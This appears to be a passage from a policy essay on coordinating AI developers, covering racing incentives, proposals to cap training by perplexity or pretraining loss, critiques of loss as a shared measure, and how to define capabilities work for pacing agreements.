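The threat of retaliation might sustain cooperation among developers, as Fearon argued it can among states. Suppose that they play the racing game repeatedly, with a 20% chance of disaster. A developer that races while its rival holds back gets 60 instead of 45, a gain of 15. If its rival then races too, it gets 30 instead of 45 in every later round, a loss of 15 each time. Racing therefore leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above 50%. But a developer that expected to win the race for good would expect no later rounds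 in which its rival could retaliate. Retaliation is therefore likely to deter cheating over small delays much better than cheating at the most dangerous stage.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Axios says fear of losing the lead to China is one obstacle to a slowdown, and reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. For the United States, the compliance cost of a long slowdown could therefore include a fall in the stock market.

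### Perplexity as a yardstick and as a limit

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI's progress by perplexity. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI published in November, is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of 2.7. When the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

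Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Developers might have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

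Loss per token needs work before laboratories can use it as a shared measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, two models with a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage predict it equally well. But if one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77.

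Measuring loss per character would solve that problem. But each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code, so scores from different laboratories still wouldn't be comparable. A shared test would have to stay out of every model's training data, so an outside evaluator might need to keep it secret and run it for everyone.

Each developer would learn more from a common test as more of its rivals took it, but public scores, like public compute figures, would give it little reason to join. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The test could still spread, because measuring loss takes little effort for companies that already track it.

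Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives his figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

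A cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the time to look for better training methods, and so continue to race each other while complying with the cap.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading laboratories, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, and it might overstate the slowdown, since laboratories would put more effort into the methods the cap left open. Still, halving the speed of progress would be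 a substantial effect for a rule based on one number.

This criticism concerns what the limit should measure. Even with a perfect measure, developers would still have to be made to obey the limit, and the same is true of a pass mark in an evaluation. Suppose that every laboratory took the same test honestly and stopped at 0.70. Each would then know when its rivals had stopped, and so when crossing the limit alone would give it the biggest advantage. Reliable measurement would also expose cheating sooner, but that deters cheating only if someone is ready to respond. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post calls for evaluators inside laboratories, which neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's mentions.

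A limit on the computing power used to improve AI would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but laboratories would need a common definition of that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Their definition has to withstand companies that relabel their research to stay under the limit. A plug standard doesn't need this protection, because a maker that mislabelled its plug would only end up with one that didn't fit.
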